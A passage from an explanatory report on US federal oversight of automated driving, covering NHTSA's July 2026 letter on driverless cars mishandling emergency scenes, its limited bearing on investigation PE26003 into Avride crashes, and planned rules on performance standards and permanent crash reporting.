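NHTSA took a harder line with driverless developers in a letter dated 8 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). It described cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". The letter has little bearing on PE26003, because NHTSA addressed it to developers of driverless systems and none of the 16 Avride crashes involved an emergency scene. Avride will have to meet the same expectation once its cars operate without a person inside who can take over the driving.

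A planned safety standard could matter more. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. The standard would have to be objective and include repeatable tests. It could specify, for example, how a car must respond when another vehicle is beside it in the lane it is about to enter. ODI could then judge a lane change against that requirement instead of having to argue that the driving was unreasonably risky.

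The agency has not published a proposed standard, and federal safety rules usually take years to complete, so Avride could well be running driverless cars in Dallas before one takes effect. NHTSA is also drafting a rule to make crash reporting permanent. Without continued reporting, outsiders would have no regular way to see whether Avride's cars still steer into other vehicles.
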